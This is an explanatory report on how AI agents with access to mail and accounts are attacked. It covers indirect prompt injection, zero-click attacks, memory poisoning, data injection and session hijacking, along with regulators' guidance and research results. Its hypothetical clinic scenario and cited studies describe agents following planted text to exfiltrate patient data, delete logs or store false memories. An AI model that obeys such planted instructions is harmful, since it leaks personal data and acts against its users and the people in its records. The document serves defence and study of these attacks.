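# Prompt injection, zero-click attacks and session hijacking against AI agents: risks to personal data and security

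## What is an AI agent, and why do its permissions matter for personal data?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions such as reading mail, opening a web page or sending a file. An agent can send email to other people or write to a company's database, whereas a chatbot only replies to the person who asked. To do this, the agent needs access to somebody's accounts, and strangers write much of the mail and web content it reads. Attackers exploit this combination through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against the intentions of its user or operator. If the injection works, the attacker can use the agent's access without learning a password.

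No law yet defines "AI agent". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has suggested a working definition: a system that combines large language models with other tools and can probably handle various inputs, plan, reason, act and learn. The law firm Slaughter and May reports this definition in *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. The Spanish regulator AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an agent more simply as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal.

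### The agent loop in a clinic's mailbox

A clinic might connect an AI agent to its shared mailbox. The agent reads incoming messages, searches past correspondence with patients and drafts replies for a receptionist to check. It sends routine replies, such as appointment times, on its own. This example is hypothetical, but the arrangement is ordinary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and identifies six business products whose agents can start work in response to an event, such as a new email, and finish without human involvement.

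Suppose a patient writes to ask whether the clinic has sent her test results to her specialist. The software around the model first assembles a context, which is all the text the model is given at one time. In this example, the context contains the clinic's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the patient's message. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a search of the correspondence for the patient's name.

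The model can access the mailbox only through an ordinary program. It outputs text that names a tool and gives the search terms, and the program runs the search, adds the results to the context and queries the model again. Once the old letters are in its context, the model may request another search, this time for the specialist's name, and then a draft reply. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request.

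*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Each new query repeats the previous one and adds the latest tool result at the end, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The context therefore keeps growing until it nears the model's limit, when Codex replaces it with a shorter one. For the clinic, a sentence from a letter found in the second step is normally still in the context at the ninth, when the model fills in the address for the reply.

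Codex also labels messages in the context by role. System instructions rank above the developer's, which rank above the user's. But the model receives the labels and the text together as one long sequence. Prompt injection exploits the fact that nothing in the loop itself forces the model to treat a stranger's letter only as information.

### Logins, cookies and access tokens

When a person logs in to webmail, the service checks the password once and gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. A session is the period in which the service treats that browser as logged in. Programs more often use an access token, a credential that lets its holder use a service without entering a password. Under OAuth, the usual protocol for this, the user logs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions, such as reading or sending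 mail. The service then issues the program a token limited to those permissions.

Agents use all of these routes. Twenty of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that the first design of MCP had no authentication; its developers have since settled on OAuth. Some agents instead use an API key, a fixed string that often gives access to everything a service offers to programs. Others work in the user's browser with the user's cookies. Some view the screen and control the cursor. The AEPD considers this an indirect grant of privileges, because the agent can then see and do whatever the user can.

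Many people already give AI agents their passwords, despite decades of advice against sharing credentials, according to *Back to the Future* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also warns about ordinary access tokens and API keys. Any person or program that obtains one can use it, and the service has no proof that the holder is the rightful one. People often leave these tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

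One remedy is to keep the credential away from the agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers designs such as MiniScope, in which an intermediary makes the requests and the agent never sees a reusable credential. This helps against credential theft, but much less once an attacker is steering the agent, because the agent can still ask the intermediary for anything within its permissions.

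### Telling an agent from its user

A service that receives a valid cookie or token normally treats the request as the user's own. OAuth fits agents badly because they act long after the user has left and chain calls across several services in one task. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the relevant standards, developers who apply OAuth to agents unmodified end up with an agent that either replays the user's token or holds an overly broad fixed key. South adds that services often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's. If the clinic's assistant runs on a receptionist's account and sends a file to the wrong address at three in the morning, the mail log may show only that the receptionist sent it.

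To fix this, South proposes delegated authority, in which a credential names both the person who gave permission and the agent acting on it. The technical components exist, but people have yet to agree on how to use them. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still lists its project on the subject, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, as soliciting comments.

Identifying an AI agent to websites on the open web is mostly voluntary. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, seven of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a site could verify where they came from.

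Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop inside a user's logged-in Amazon account. Amazon sued, alleging among other things that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human customer's, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court lifted the order in August because of how the assistant works, as Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the site. All the traffic that reaches Amazon comes from the user's computer, so for the purposes of anti-hacking law it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The ruling is preliminary and leaves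 contract claims open, and the outcome might be different for an agent whose maker's servers contacted Amazon directly.

Websites can still detect agents, at least in tests. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and had seven browsing agents (1,000 trials each) and 56 students use it. The technical details of the browser gave limited help, because several agents shared the same ones. Behaviour was much more useful, since some agents pasted text where people type, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier that used such features detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, caught one. The classifier had been trained on those same seven agents, an advantage that Cloudflare may not have had, and Wang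 and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. The results still suggest that services could detect agents better than they do now. But even a mail provider that knew for certain an agent was at work would not know whether the agent was following the clinic's wishes or an attacker's.

### What the clinic's assistant can reach

The assistant has four tools, which is few by current standards.

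| Tool | What it opens | Whose data it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Read incoming mail | New messages and attachments from anyone who knows the address | The sender, and anyone the sender mentions |
| Search correspondence | Years of letters, referrals, results and complaints | Present and former patients, their relatives, other doctors, staff |
| Draft a reply | Text that waits in the mailbox for a receptionist | The recipient, and anyone whose details the model copies in |
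| Send a reply | A message to an address outside the clinic | The same people, with the data now beyond the clinic's control |

Few of these people chose the assistant. The archive includes data about a man who wrote to the clinic in 2019 and has since moved away. It also includes data about his sister, whose illness he mentioned when the doctor asked about his family, and who may never have heard of the clinic. The AEPD notes that this is true of agents in general, because mailboxes and shared files hold data about the agent's users, people whose cases the organisation is handling, and others who are only mentioned in the documents.

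Data protection law defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor is the body that handles it on the controller's behalf. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost or altered, or disclosed or accessed without authority.

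The clinic is therefore the controller. A company that runs the assistant for it as a service is a processor. The AEPD also treats an outside language-model provider as a processor if it receives patients' letters in the course of the work. But when a clinic's agent sends treatment costs to a patient's insurer, the AEPD treats the insurer as a second controller, just as it would if a clerk had sent them. The UK regulator, the ICO, says in *Tech futures* that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. A breach can also happen without a break-in. If hidden text in an incoming message leads the assistant to send one patient's results to a stranger, that is a breach even though every login was valid.

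The possible size of that breach depends mostly on the assistant's permissions. If the model misreads a request or follows a planted instruction, it can act on that error with all the access the clinic granted. The standard safeguard is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The ICO describes connecting a system to databases it does not need as a sign of poor implementation. South recommends a stricter rule, that an agent's permissions should be consistent with those of the people who will receive its output. Under that rule, the clinic's assistant could use only information that a patient may see when replying to that patient, so an assistant with access to the whole mailbox would break the rule whenever it answered a letter.

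Least privilege is harder to achieve than it sounds. Traditional tokens carry broad, fixed permissions, as NIST acknowledges, and permission to "read mail" usually covers all of it. Newer specifications allow narrower permissions, which could limit an agent to one patient's correspondence for the length of one task. But someone then has to work out in advance what the task will need, and much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to. South accepts that granting a flexible agent permissions broad enough for its work ahead of time conflicts with least privilege. If the agent instead asks for approval each time, users who face a stream of requests begin to approve them by reflex.

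### Attacks on agents and attacks by agents

News about "AI attacks" mixes two kinds of event. In an attack on an agent, someone turns the agent against the people it works for or the people whose data it can reach, as with the stranger's message to the clinic. In an attack by an agent, an intruder uses their own agent to break into other people's systems, and the victim may not use AI at all. The two require different defences. Restricting the assistant's permissions limits what a planted instruction can do through it, but doesn't stop an intruder's agent from probing the clinic's web server, where software updates and strong passwords matter more.

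The research literature also blurs the distinction between misusing an AI agent and attacking one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) leaves human misuse of AI to a separate literature. Yet it cites both an espionage campaign orchestrated by an AI system and a flaw in a browser extension for the Claude model as confirmation that attackers are exploiting agents' weak points. The browser flaw supports that claim, but the espionage campaign mainly shows what an attacker can do with an agent. It is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could take over the clinic's assistant.

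An attacker who takes control of the clinic's assistant could use it to send deceptive mail to patients, who would have good reason to trust the address. The assistant would then be both a victim's tool and an attacker's tool. The permissions the clinic gave it determine how many patients it can write to.

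## Which attacks on agents have regulators warned about?

Several data protection and cybersecurity authorities published warnings about AI agents in 2026. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, gave the fullest list of attacks in a guide it issued in February. The guide is for organisations that process personal data with agents, and excludes private use at home. The AEPD doesn't claim to cover every threat, because the technology is changing too quickly.

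### Threats with and without an attacker

The AEPD divides threats into those from authorised and unauthorised processing of personal data. Authorised processing is legal but can still harm people or expose their data. Processing is unauthorised when someone collects, accesses, uses or discloses data without a legal basis, valid consent or express permission.

Fifteen of the AEPD's headings concern authorised processing, and most of these threats need no attacker. The clinic's assistant might store notes on one patient in its long-term memory and then use them when answering another, because nobody separated the two cases. An agent that researches people online could search hundreds of sources and compile a detailed profile that the organisation has no legal basis to hold. A human supervisor might approve a bad reply out of misplaced trust in the system. The AEPD adds that organisations are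 then tempted to blame the supervisor for a fault in the design.

The only headings that concern unauthorised processing are prompt injection, the failure or impersonation of outside services that the agent relies on, and illicit access to the agent's memory and activity logs. The AEPD counts a prompt injection as unauthorised even when a legitimate user types it, since a clinic that lets a receptionist use its assistant has not given the receptionist permission to attack it. The AEPD considers agents that handle several kinds of data especially vulnerable to indirect injection, where the attacker places instructions in content the agent reads. Each format an agent can interpret, such as a PDF or an image, gives the attacker another way to deliver those instructions.

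Attackers also benefit from the weaknesses that the AEPD lists under authorised processing, such as an assistant's unrestricted access to old letters.

### The AEPD's twelve forms of attack

Under prompt injection, the AEPD describes twelve forms of attack and notes that attackers can combine some of them.

Four of the forms concern how planted text reaches the model and when it takes effect. In a zero-click attack, the agent only has to process the content, for example to summarise an incoming email, and the user doesn't have to do anything. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants a malicious document in the files or stored memory that the agent consults, where it can distort later decisions about people who had nothing to do with the attack. A "long pipeline" attack introduces false information at an early step. The agent then transforms this information and mixes it with genuine data,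 and by the later steps has lost track of where it came from. A delayed trigger is content that takes effect only when the agent reaches a particular kind of task, such as exporting a file. A clinic that inspected mail only on arrival could therefore miss an attack that takes effect days later.

Two more forms concern why the model follows the planted text. In social engineering aimed at AI, attackers use the same methods that fraudsters use on people, such as false claims of authority and invented urgency. In context confusion, attackers take advantage of the model receiving instructions and outside data together, so their text can change which goals it prioritizes. Most successful injections probably involve one or both, so these are closer to explanations than to separate attacks.

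The remaining six are mostly about what an attacker can do with the agent's access:

- **Privilege escalation using tools:** the attacker gets the agent to call tools that its task doesn't require, in order to reach confidential data or send it outside.
- **Session hijacking and lateral movement:** many agents are logged in to mail, customer records and messaging at once, so one malicious command may let the attacker move between them with the user's own permissions and access tokens.
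- **Data exfiltration through web addresses:** the agent includes sensitive information in a request to the attacker's server.
- **Ransomware and deletion:** an agent that manages files could delete records or lock staff out of them. At the clinic this would be a personal data breach even if no letter ever left the building.
- **Screen control:** an agent that can see the desktop may process other people's emails and documents for purposes they never agreed to, such as training a model.
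- **Attacks on the workflow platform:** an intruder targets the software that runs the agent's steps, for example by stealing access tokens or exploiting exposed keys.

The last two forms don't fit well under prompt injection. Screen control can be a problem even without an attacker, if the company that supplies the agent reuses data from the screen. A thief who finds an exposed key doesn't need to plant any text, so a filter for malicious instructions wouldn't help. The twelve forms are more useful as a checklist than as a classification, and the AEPD doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

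### Leakage through innocent-looking questions

The AEPD also describes an attack it calls model leakage, which it classifies under authorised processing. The attacker extracts confidential information slowly, through questions that each look harmless. The answers might reveal a work schedule, somebody's role or a link between two users. Error messages can also reveal too much. With enough answers, the attacker can reconstruct information that the agent would have withheld if asked for it directly.

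The AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent with a single long-term memory for all its cases. A customer could use the agent to infer personal details about other customers, or about the employees who work with it.

This attack probably falls under authorised processing because the person is allowed to ask each question. But that is hard to reconcile with the AEPD's treatment of direct prompt injection, where permission to use an agent doesn't include permission to attack it. An organisation that looks only for forbidden requests will not detect this attack. Some summaries of the guide call it "shadow-leak", which is easily confused with ShadowLeak, the name security researchers gave to a specific flaw in ChatGPT's research agent.

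### The UK regulator's two documents

The UK's ICO covers attacks much more briefly. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, mentions attackers who distort an agent's goals, attack or manipulate its reasoning, or poison the data in its memory. The chapter doesn't explain how these attacks work, but refers to a catalogue from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. The AEPD also lists memory poisoning. The other attacks the ICO mentions are effects that several of the AEPD's attacks could produce.

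The ICO says that, to be useful, a personal assistant agent might need a person's messages, calendar, accounts and possibly identity documents, along with information about everyone that person deals with. It warns that combining all this could undermine existing protections, including encryption, and increase the risk of surveillance and data breaches.

The January report has little formal weight. The ICO presents it as "early thoughts", and according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the report states that it is not meant as guidance.

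The ICO's blog post *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (May 2026) is more specific about attacks. It includes indirect prompt injection and a variant called tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in the metadata of a tool that the agent uses. The AEPD does not list tool poisoning separately. However, agents are a small part of the ICO's post. Five of its seven main risks are attacks by criminals who use AI, such as convincing phishing emails and automated searches for software flaws. The other two, data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, are attacks on AI systems.

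The post also sets out what the ICO expects of any organisation that holds personal data, including the five technical controls in Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security. UK data protection law already requires appropriate security measures, although a blog post cannot create a legal duty. An organisation that ignored the ICO's published expectations might find it harder to defend its measures after a breach.

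### Warnings about OpenClaw

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that came out in November 2025 and spread very quickly in China, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*. The AP urged people not to use such agents on systems that hold private or confidential data.

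The Dutch government backed this advice in April in a written answer to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). State Secretary Aerdts said that agents with wide access to apps and information sources could lead to account takeovers, hacking and data breaches, and recommended great restraint with experimental agents such as OpenClaw. The government's 2025 survey of generative AI in the public sector had found no sign of frequent use of autonomous assistants, so the advice came before most Dutch public bodies were using them much.

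Under the AP's warning, which is not a ban, someone could still try OpenClaw on a computer with nothing sensitive on it. Aerdts pointed to binding rules in the EU's AI Act, under which an assistant that grades pupils or serves as a medical device will have to meet strict requirements. If its risks can't be adequately reduced, nobody may use it for that purpose.

Freshfields reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD, also named OpenClaw in an early media statement. The PCPD later issued guidance on agents in general, which it announced on 25 August in *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026). Extensive access is the first of five examples of risk in the guidance. The PCPD (2026) explains that agents often have higher access rights by default and can reach files, emails, account credentials and anything stored in the browser.

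The PCPD is more concerned about plugins and "skills", the add-ons that extend what an agent can do, than about prompt injection, which is not one of the five. An add-on that nobody has reviewed may contain malicious code, which hackers could use to take over the user's accounts or the whole computer. This differs from the planted email at the clinic because the user installs the attacker's program.

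The PCPD also applies five of its nine recommendations to individuals. Its checklist, based on guidelines from a Chinese national standards committee, covers the steps from choosing an agent to uninstalling it. The PCPD advises users to export any data worth keeping before uninstalling the agent, and to clean up the system afterwards. It describes this guidance as "for general reference only", although it ties its recommendations to Hong Kong's privacy ordinance, which is binding. Hong Kong has no regulation specific to agents so far.

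### The joint guidance from five countries

On 1 May 2026, CISA and five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Personal data is only one of the agencies' concerns.

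The agencies give an example of prompt injection in which a phishing email leads a mail-reading agent to download malware. Most of their scenarios involve permissions. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs show only routine activity by a trusted agent. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program with many permissions that carries out an action for someone who has no right to it.

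In another scenario, which involves no hidden text, an employee without the necessary rights asks an agent that installs software updates to delete security logs as well. The agent does so because its own permissions allow it and the system doesn't check who asked.

The agencies also warn about attackers who steal an agent's keys, which is easier if several agents share a key or nobody changes it. Other attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate tools. In systems with several agents, one compromised agent can pass false information or malicious plans to the rest. The scenarios illustrate attacks the agencies consider plausible but don't show how often they happen.

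The agencies' advice is not legally binding, but it is the most restrictive from any authority. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

### Where the authorities agree and differ

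| Document | Audience | Status | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEPD, February | Organisations that process personal data | Guide to applying data protection law | Use agents within controls chosen on evidence |
| ICO, January | Organisations that develop or use agents | Early thinking | Justify the agent's access and keep responsibility for it |
| ICO, May | Organisations that hold personal data | Blog post with stated expectations | Use several layers of defence and restrict access |
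| Dutch AP, February | People and organisations considering OpenClaw or similar agents | Public warning | Keep these agents off systems with private or confidential data |
| PCPD, August | Organisations and individuals | General reference | Grant minimum access and check add-ons |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Voluntary recommendations | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

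The authorities all treat broad access as making attacks worse. The joint guidance states that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. The ICO tells organisations not to give agents information just because it might be useful one day. The AEPD adopts the Rule of Two, which says an unsupervised agent should combine at most two of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to act or communicate externally.

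This agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent documents would be, because the authorities draw on some of the same material. For example, the ICO and the joint guidance both refer to OWASP. But the case for restricting an agent's access doesn't depend on how many regulators endorse it, because a hijacked agent can't disclose data it has no access to.

The authorities differ, even within Britain, over what an organisation should do with a useful agent that handles sensitive data. The ICO mentions managing healthcare records as a case where an agent might use sensitive data by design, subject to extra legal requirements. The joint guidance, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote, recommends agents only for non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out the clinic's assistant.

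A Spanish clinic could probably keep its assistant, but it would have to change the setup. The AEPD's example of an unacceptable setup is an agent that accepts any incoming email, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts automatically. The clinic could have a receptionist approve every reply or cut off the assistant's access to patient records. The AEPD criticises both rejecting agents irrationally and accepting them uncritically. It also warns against "security theatre", meaning safeguards that an organisation accumulates without evidence that they work.

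Part of the difference comes from the authorities' jobs. A data protection regulator applies a law that permits sensitive processing under certain conditions, so it tends to explain how to meet those conditions, while a cybersecurity agency can simply advise against a risk. The Dutch AP's advice on OpenClaw was a response to a particular kind of experimental software, and it doesn't settle whether a clinic should use a commercial agent with tighter controls.

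*Saltan las alarmas por las posibles vulneraciones de seguridad de la IA* (Zahinos González, 2026) reports that in October the AEPD published ten recommendations for users of agents, covering permissions, memory, history and privacy. Hennis (2026) sums up the advice in the title *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, that it had been in contact with several global technology companies in the preceding weeks about agents and the training of related models. The commission is the lead authority for these companies under EU data protection law. Its involvement could matter a good deal for security, because the companies that make agents choose the default permissions, and many users never change them.

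## Why can text that an agent reads take control of it?

A stranger's text can take control of an agent because the model receives it in the same sequence as its instructions, and the role labels in that sequence don't enforce a boundary. Training teaches the model to give some parts of the sequence more weight than others, but a stranger's text can sometimes override this learned tendency.

### A hostile message in the clinic's mailbox

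Suppose someone sends the clinic a message containing a passage meant for the assistant, perhaps in a form that staff can't see. When a receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the message enters the assistant's context after the clinic's standing instructions and the receptionist's request.

The model would normally output a summary next, but the planted passage might cause it to output a request to search the archive for a patient's name, and then a request to send the results to an outside address. The program that runs the tools checks whether each request is well formed and within the assistant's permissions. Both requests pass, so the program carries them out.

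The failure happened inside the model, which turned a stranger's words into a tool request. The mail server delivered the message correctly, the tool returned it accurately, and the program ran permitted actions. The program can't detect the failure because a request that began with the stranger looks the same as one that began with the receptionist.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

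On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoned a translation task because the text to be translated contained a different instruction. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that developers were building products the same way, by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Three days later, a recruitment startup released an automated Twitter account that worked this way, and users quickly made it post nonsense and threats.

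These were direct injections, because the attacker typed the text to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect injections in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). These reach the model through content it reads while working for someone else. They built a chat application on GPT-4 with mock tools for mail, web search and memory, and also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat. Invisible text on a web page could steer Bing Chat when a user opened the page beside the chat. In the mock mail application, a planted message led the model to send the injected text to the user's contacts.

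Greshake and colleagues often needed to give the model only a goal, and it generated the steps to reach it. In most cases, the planted text kept influencing the model for the rest of the conversation. They reported no success rates, so their demonstrations show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it works. A similar attack on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot became much less effective inside larger applications.

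People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules. Willison (2024) complained about this in the post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". The note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if it combines untrusted text with a developer's trusted text. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* similarly distinguishes overriding a developer's instructions from bypassing a model's safety mechanisms.

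Jailbreaking and prompt injection need different defences. A person who talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon has jailbroken it, and a model can learn to refuse that request whoever makes it. But a clinic may want its assistant to send test results to specialists. Whether sending them is harmful depends on who asked and where the results are going, so a model that refuses every request that is dangerous in itself could still follow a planted instruction to send them to an attacker.

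An attacker can use an indirect injection to deliver a jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat's filters blocked some text when a user typed it, but Bing Chat accepted the same text from a web page.

### Role confusion

The markers that show a model who is speaking began as a convenience. Early models continued whatever text they received, so people wrote their questions like a script, with a labelled space for the answer. Developers later replaced these labels with tags that the software adds automatically. They also added tags for the model's reasoning and for tool results, and came to rely on all of these tags for security.

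In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models use the role tags to identify the speaker. This is hard to measure in ordinary conversations, because text with a user's tag nearly always sounds like a user too. They therefore wrapped neutral passages from the web in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. The words were the same each time, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

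They next applied the probes to 200 real conversations in each of four models. When they put users' messages inside the tags for tool output, the probes still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the text came from a user. The probability for "tool" never rose above 20%. Inside these models, text that sounds like a user is hard to tell apart from text tagged as a user's, and when the style and the tag conflict, the style usually has more influence.

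The probe's score for how strongly it identifies a command as a user's also predicts which attacks work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page. They kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it, which changed the command's score. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

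This correlation could have other causes, since some of the surrounding text may have been more persuasive. Another experiment by Ye and colleagues provides better evidence. They took planted text that imitated a trusted role and reworded it to remove the imitation while keeping the argument. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that when models resist injection, they mostly do so by recognising familiar attacks. A model that relies on this will miss unfamiliar attacks and may also treat legitimate requests as attacks. At the clinic, an assistant that had learned to treat any request to send out patient data as suspect would be safer but much less useful to the receptionist. A model that could reliably identify commands that came from a web page could ignore them however the attacker phrased them.

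The probes also identified a passage less as a system instruction the further into the context it appeared, and adding the proper tags made no difference. This may explain why long system instructions tend to become less effective. If a clinic wrote twenty pages of rules for its assistant, the last few pages might have little effect.

The probes need access to a model's internals, and Ye and colleagues used them only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They leave larger models to future work, as well as the open question of whether a different design or training method could make a model separate the roles cleanly.

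### False data without an instruction

A model that never obeyed a stranger's command could still be misled about the facts. When an agent receives an email, the mail system has filled in the sender's address, and the sender has written the subject and body. The agent has good reason to trust the address more than the body, but the model receives both as text.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, in which the model mistakes part of an attacker's text for data that a tool itself supplied. For example, it might read part of one email's body as a second email from somebody the user knows. The agent continues the user's task, but with false information.

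Choi and colleagues formally define the difference between instruction injection and data injection. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text. In both attacks the model receives *I*, *T* and *U + A*, because the attacker can write only in the untrusted data. After a successful instruction injection, the model responds roughly as if it had received *I + A*, *T* and *U*. After a successful data injection, it responds roughly as if it had received *I*, *T + A* and *U*.

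This is different from an ordinary lie. A receptionist might believe someone who writes to the clinic claiming to be a specialist, but the receptionist's screen shows the real sender's address in a separate field that the body of the message can't change. The mail program also keeps the address separate from the body, and only the model misreads the record.

Choi and colleagues compared data injections with instruction injections using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. They added 108 data injections to the 935 instruction injections already in the set. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in any configuration, while data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time when the agent had no added defences. A filter designed to spot planted instructions flagged 326 of the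 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections.

The gap probably exaggerates how much more dangerous data injection is. Developers have had time to train models against attacks like those in AgentDojo, which dates from 2024, whereas the data injections were new. Models might improve on these too once developers train against them. For the same reason, a near-zero score on well-known attacks is poor evidence that a model has a working boundary, which fits the findings of Ye and colleagues.

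Choi and colleagues also demonstrated data injection against six real products, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex. Depending on the product, an attacker could make an agent click a button the user hadn't chosen or run the attacker's commands on a developer's computer. The attacker has to know how the agent lays out its data, but can often find this out. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

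The clicking attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gives the parts of a page random labels that an attacker can't predict. Choi and colleagues also tried random labels on their benchmark. The success rate of data injection fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a bank history. The agent included the item in its total even though the label was wrong.

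### Memory poisoning and delayed triggers

In the attacks described so far, the planted text stops influencing the agent once it leaves the context. Long-term memory removes that limit. Models have no memory of their own, as the AEPD explains, so developers add it as a separate component. It can hold facts about the user, records of earlier tasks and rules for future ones, and some agents revise those rules themselves. If planted text ends up among the rules, it can act as a standing instruction in later sessions.

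In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used a mock application to show that planted text can affect a model in a later session. The model saved the text in its notes, and after a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to consult them. Chu's survey of agent security, which covers work up to April 2026, found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting from one session to another.

One month later, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reported such a test with six models. For an attack on memory to work, the system must store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues planted text in documents such as news articles and legal filings to try to make an assistant store something false about its user.

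When models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored false preferences and beliefs in 64% of cases and GPT-5.5 did so in nearly all. For false memories meant to change what an agent does, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Sonnet to 97% for GPT-5.4. The memory setup also made a difference, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories with a setup like Claude's or Gemini's.

The later steps depended heavily on whether the user's new request was related to the false memory. The system retrieved the memory at least 90% of the time for related requests and at most 18% of the time for unrelated ones. Over all three steps, attacks on an agent's actions succeeded in 3–66% of cases with related requests, depending on the model, and in no more than 5% with unrelated ones.

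Memory can therefore delay an attack without any special effort by the attacker. A false note about where to send exported files could sit unused for weeks while the clinic's assistant answered questions about appointments. The system would probably retrieve the note when somebody exported a file.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems over long series of tasks. They planted text in a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The table shows the share of runs in which the attacker achieved their goal in at least one later session.

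| Memory system | Basic planted text | Text adapted to the memory system | Memory already holding about 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

The last column comes from a more varied set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. But on those tasks, filling the memory beforehand reduced the attack's effect in every system, because the planted text had to compete with everything else in storage. An agent that has worked for months may therefore be harder to poison than a new one, though Memora's 45% is still high for a single planted passage.

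Four of the five systems stored some form of the basic text in about 98% of runs or more. But Graphiti then retrieved it in only a third of later sessions, because its search returns short facts about how things are related and often leaves out the original wording. This suggests the design of the memory system can limit the damage even when the model is easy to fool.

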